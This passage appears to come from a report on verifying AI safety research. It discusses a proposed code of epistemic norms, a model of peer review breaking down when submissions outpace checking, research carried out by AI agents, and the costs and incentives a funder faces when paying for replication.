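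Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles. Several teams would try to replicate important claims and to refute them, and the field would do more to reward criticism and negative results. The evidence a claim needs would depend on how severe and irreversible the harm would be if it were wrong. Because some findings are dangerous or commercially secret, the code sets four levels of disclosure instead of requiring full publication. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, and wants the code to make claims easier to inspect and dispute.

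To find out how far current practice falls short, Navaie examined ten alignment papers.

| What the paper contained | Share of papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the worst case or under attack | 40% | 17–69% |
| Adequate openness and disclosure | 10% | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0% | 0–28% |
| A real discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 90% | 60–98% |
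| Complete reporting | 10% | 2–40% |

None of the ten papers cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. This conclusion is too strong, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that others do after reading it. A fair count would have to search later work as well. Navaie also did all the coding alone while arguing for the code. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

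In a separate trial, raters scored eight papers with the code's rubric, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.79. If they would agree half the time by chance, that means they agreed about 90% of the time. The rubric therefore seems usable, but raters can agree about a paper's documentation without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

A laboratory that adopted the code alone would publish more slowly than its rivals. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and designed the rubric for conferences, funders and laboratories to use. A large funder is well placed to solve it by applying the same rule to all its grantees. The funder would also have to pay for the extra work, or the rule would favour groups that can already afford lawyers, auditors and spare computing power.

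### When claims arrive faster than checks

Stricter standards will not help much if there are too few people to apply them. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a conference or journal that can check only some of the papers it receives. Reviewers score a checked paper at its true value, and judge the rest by proxies such as polish and benchmark gains. If *q* is the share they check, and *r* is how much proxy errors vary relative to true value, then the correlation between scores and true value is

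1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*).

Researchers divide their effort between real work and looking good. In the following example, *r* is 1 and reviewers can check 50 papers. A researcher who spends a share *e* of her effort on real work receives *e* − *e*² ÷ 4 + 1.2(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

| Papers submitted | Share checked | Correlation of scores with true value | Effort spent on real work |
|---|---|---|---|
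| 50 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.89 | 80% |
| 200 | 25% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 500 | 10% | 0.74 | 0% |

In the model built by You and colleagues, the scores still look fairly reliable with 500 papers, although nobody has a reason to do real work any more. They conclude that a prestigious conference can be in trouble long before its reputation suffers. Part of the contrast comes from the model's design, because the correlation used to judge the scores' reliability takes the papers' true values as given and so can't show that researchers have stopped trying.

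You et al. call this collapse inevitable if submissions keep growing and checking capacity does not. But the researchers in their model care only about scores, while some real researchers would do careful work even if nobody checked it. Reviewers can also concentrate on the most important claims instead of choosing at random, and AI can help them check more.

The paper mainly recommends using AI for that purpose. A program that tests a paper's claims about its code gives reviewers new evidence, while one that predicts human reviewers' scores adds scores without any more checking. A checking tool can still fail if it accepts authors' statements as evidence. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but they could fool it with invented justifications.

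The price of a check also means little unless the check settles something. You et al. divide a check's cost by its decisiveness, a number between 0 and 1. Verifying a proof for $10,000 has an effective cost of $10,000 if it settles the matter (a decisiveness of 1). A $2,000 review of an argument about future AI has an effective cost of $40,000 if its decisiveness is 0.05. Cheap reviews of theory may therefore be worse value than careful replications of experiments that look more expensive.

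#### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now produce research faster than people can judge it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had already studied those questions rejected both results. Two cases cannot give a failure rate, and the researchers may have preferred their own approaches. But their earlier work made them unusually well-qualified judges, and a funder would rarely have such people available for every result an agent produces.

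Agents did better on problems with a score. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) report that automated researchers mitigated ten target failures that could be scored. With a score, an agent can try a change, keep it if the score improves, and repeat this a thousand times without asking anyone. If an expert had to spend an hour judging each attempt, a thousand attempts would take about half a working year of the expert's time. Automated research will therefore speed up the measurable parts of AI safety most, even if theory is just as important.

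A score is also less trustworthy when it is the best of many attempts. If a test with random errors is used to measure a thousand equally good versions of a method, the highest score will typically be more than three standard deviations above the average by luck alone. A funder should therefore judge the chosen version on a test that the agent has never seen. This removes the bias from picking the highest score, but not any fault that both tests share.

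### Who would pay, and how much

No one appears to have published a count of how many AI safety results independent teams have tried to replicate and how many held up. Some findings have changed when researchers re-examined them, such as an apparent trade-off that vanished when Wang and colleagues tested more models. A funder could commission a count. If 20 of 30 randomly chosen results held up, the true rate for the field would probably be between 49% and 81%, which is imprecise but much better than having no estimate.

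A funder can reduce the cost of routine replication by checking only a random sample of results. Suppose a $20 million programme makes 40 grants of $500,000, and repeating the main experiment costs $100,000. Replicating every result would add 20% to the cost of each grant and leave enough money for 33 grants. Replicating a random fifth would add only 4% on average and leave enough for 38. If a replication exposes a bad result 80% of the time, a group with a bad result would then face a 16% chance of exposure. In the central model's example, that would be enough to keep unmotivated people out when outside money is 0.40, though nobody knows what rate the real field needs.

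The funder should pay for these checks and choose who does them. Grantees who hire their own checkers will tend to pick friendly ones, and AI companies have a stake in the results. Smaller funders may wait for someone else to pay, since everyone benefits from learning that a result is wrong. Coefficient Giving has the least reason to wait because, as the largest donor, it would get much of the benefit itself. But it may dislike learning that its own grants failed, so it should commit in advance to publishing every replication.

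A funder should not automatically cut a group's funding after a failed replication. The replicating team may have made a mistake, and wrongly punishing good groups can be worse than not checking at all. The funder could let the original team reply and pay for another attempt if the two teams still disagree. It could also pay replicators the same fee whatever they find, with a bonus only for faults that a third team confirms.

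A fixed share of each grant for checking would soon be too little if AI makes research much cheaper to produce. When a result costs $100,000 to produce and $10,000 to check, checking makes up 9% of the total cost. If the cost of producing it falls to $5,000 and the cost of checking stays the same, checking makes up 67%. A funder that kept spending $1 million on research and $100,000 on checks would get 200 results instead of 10, but could still check only 10.
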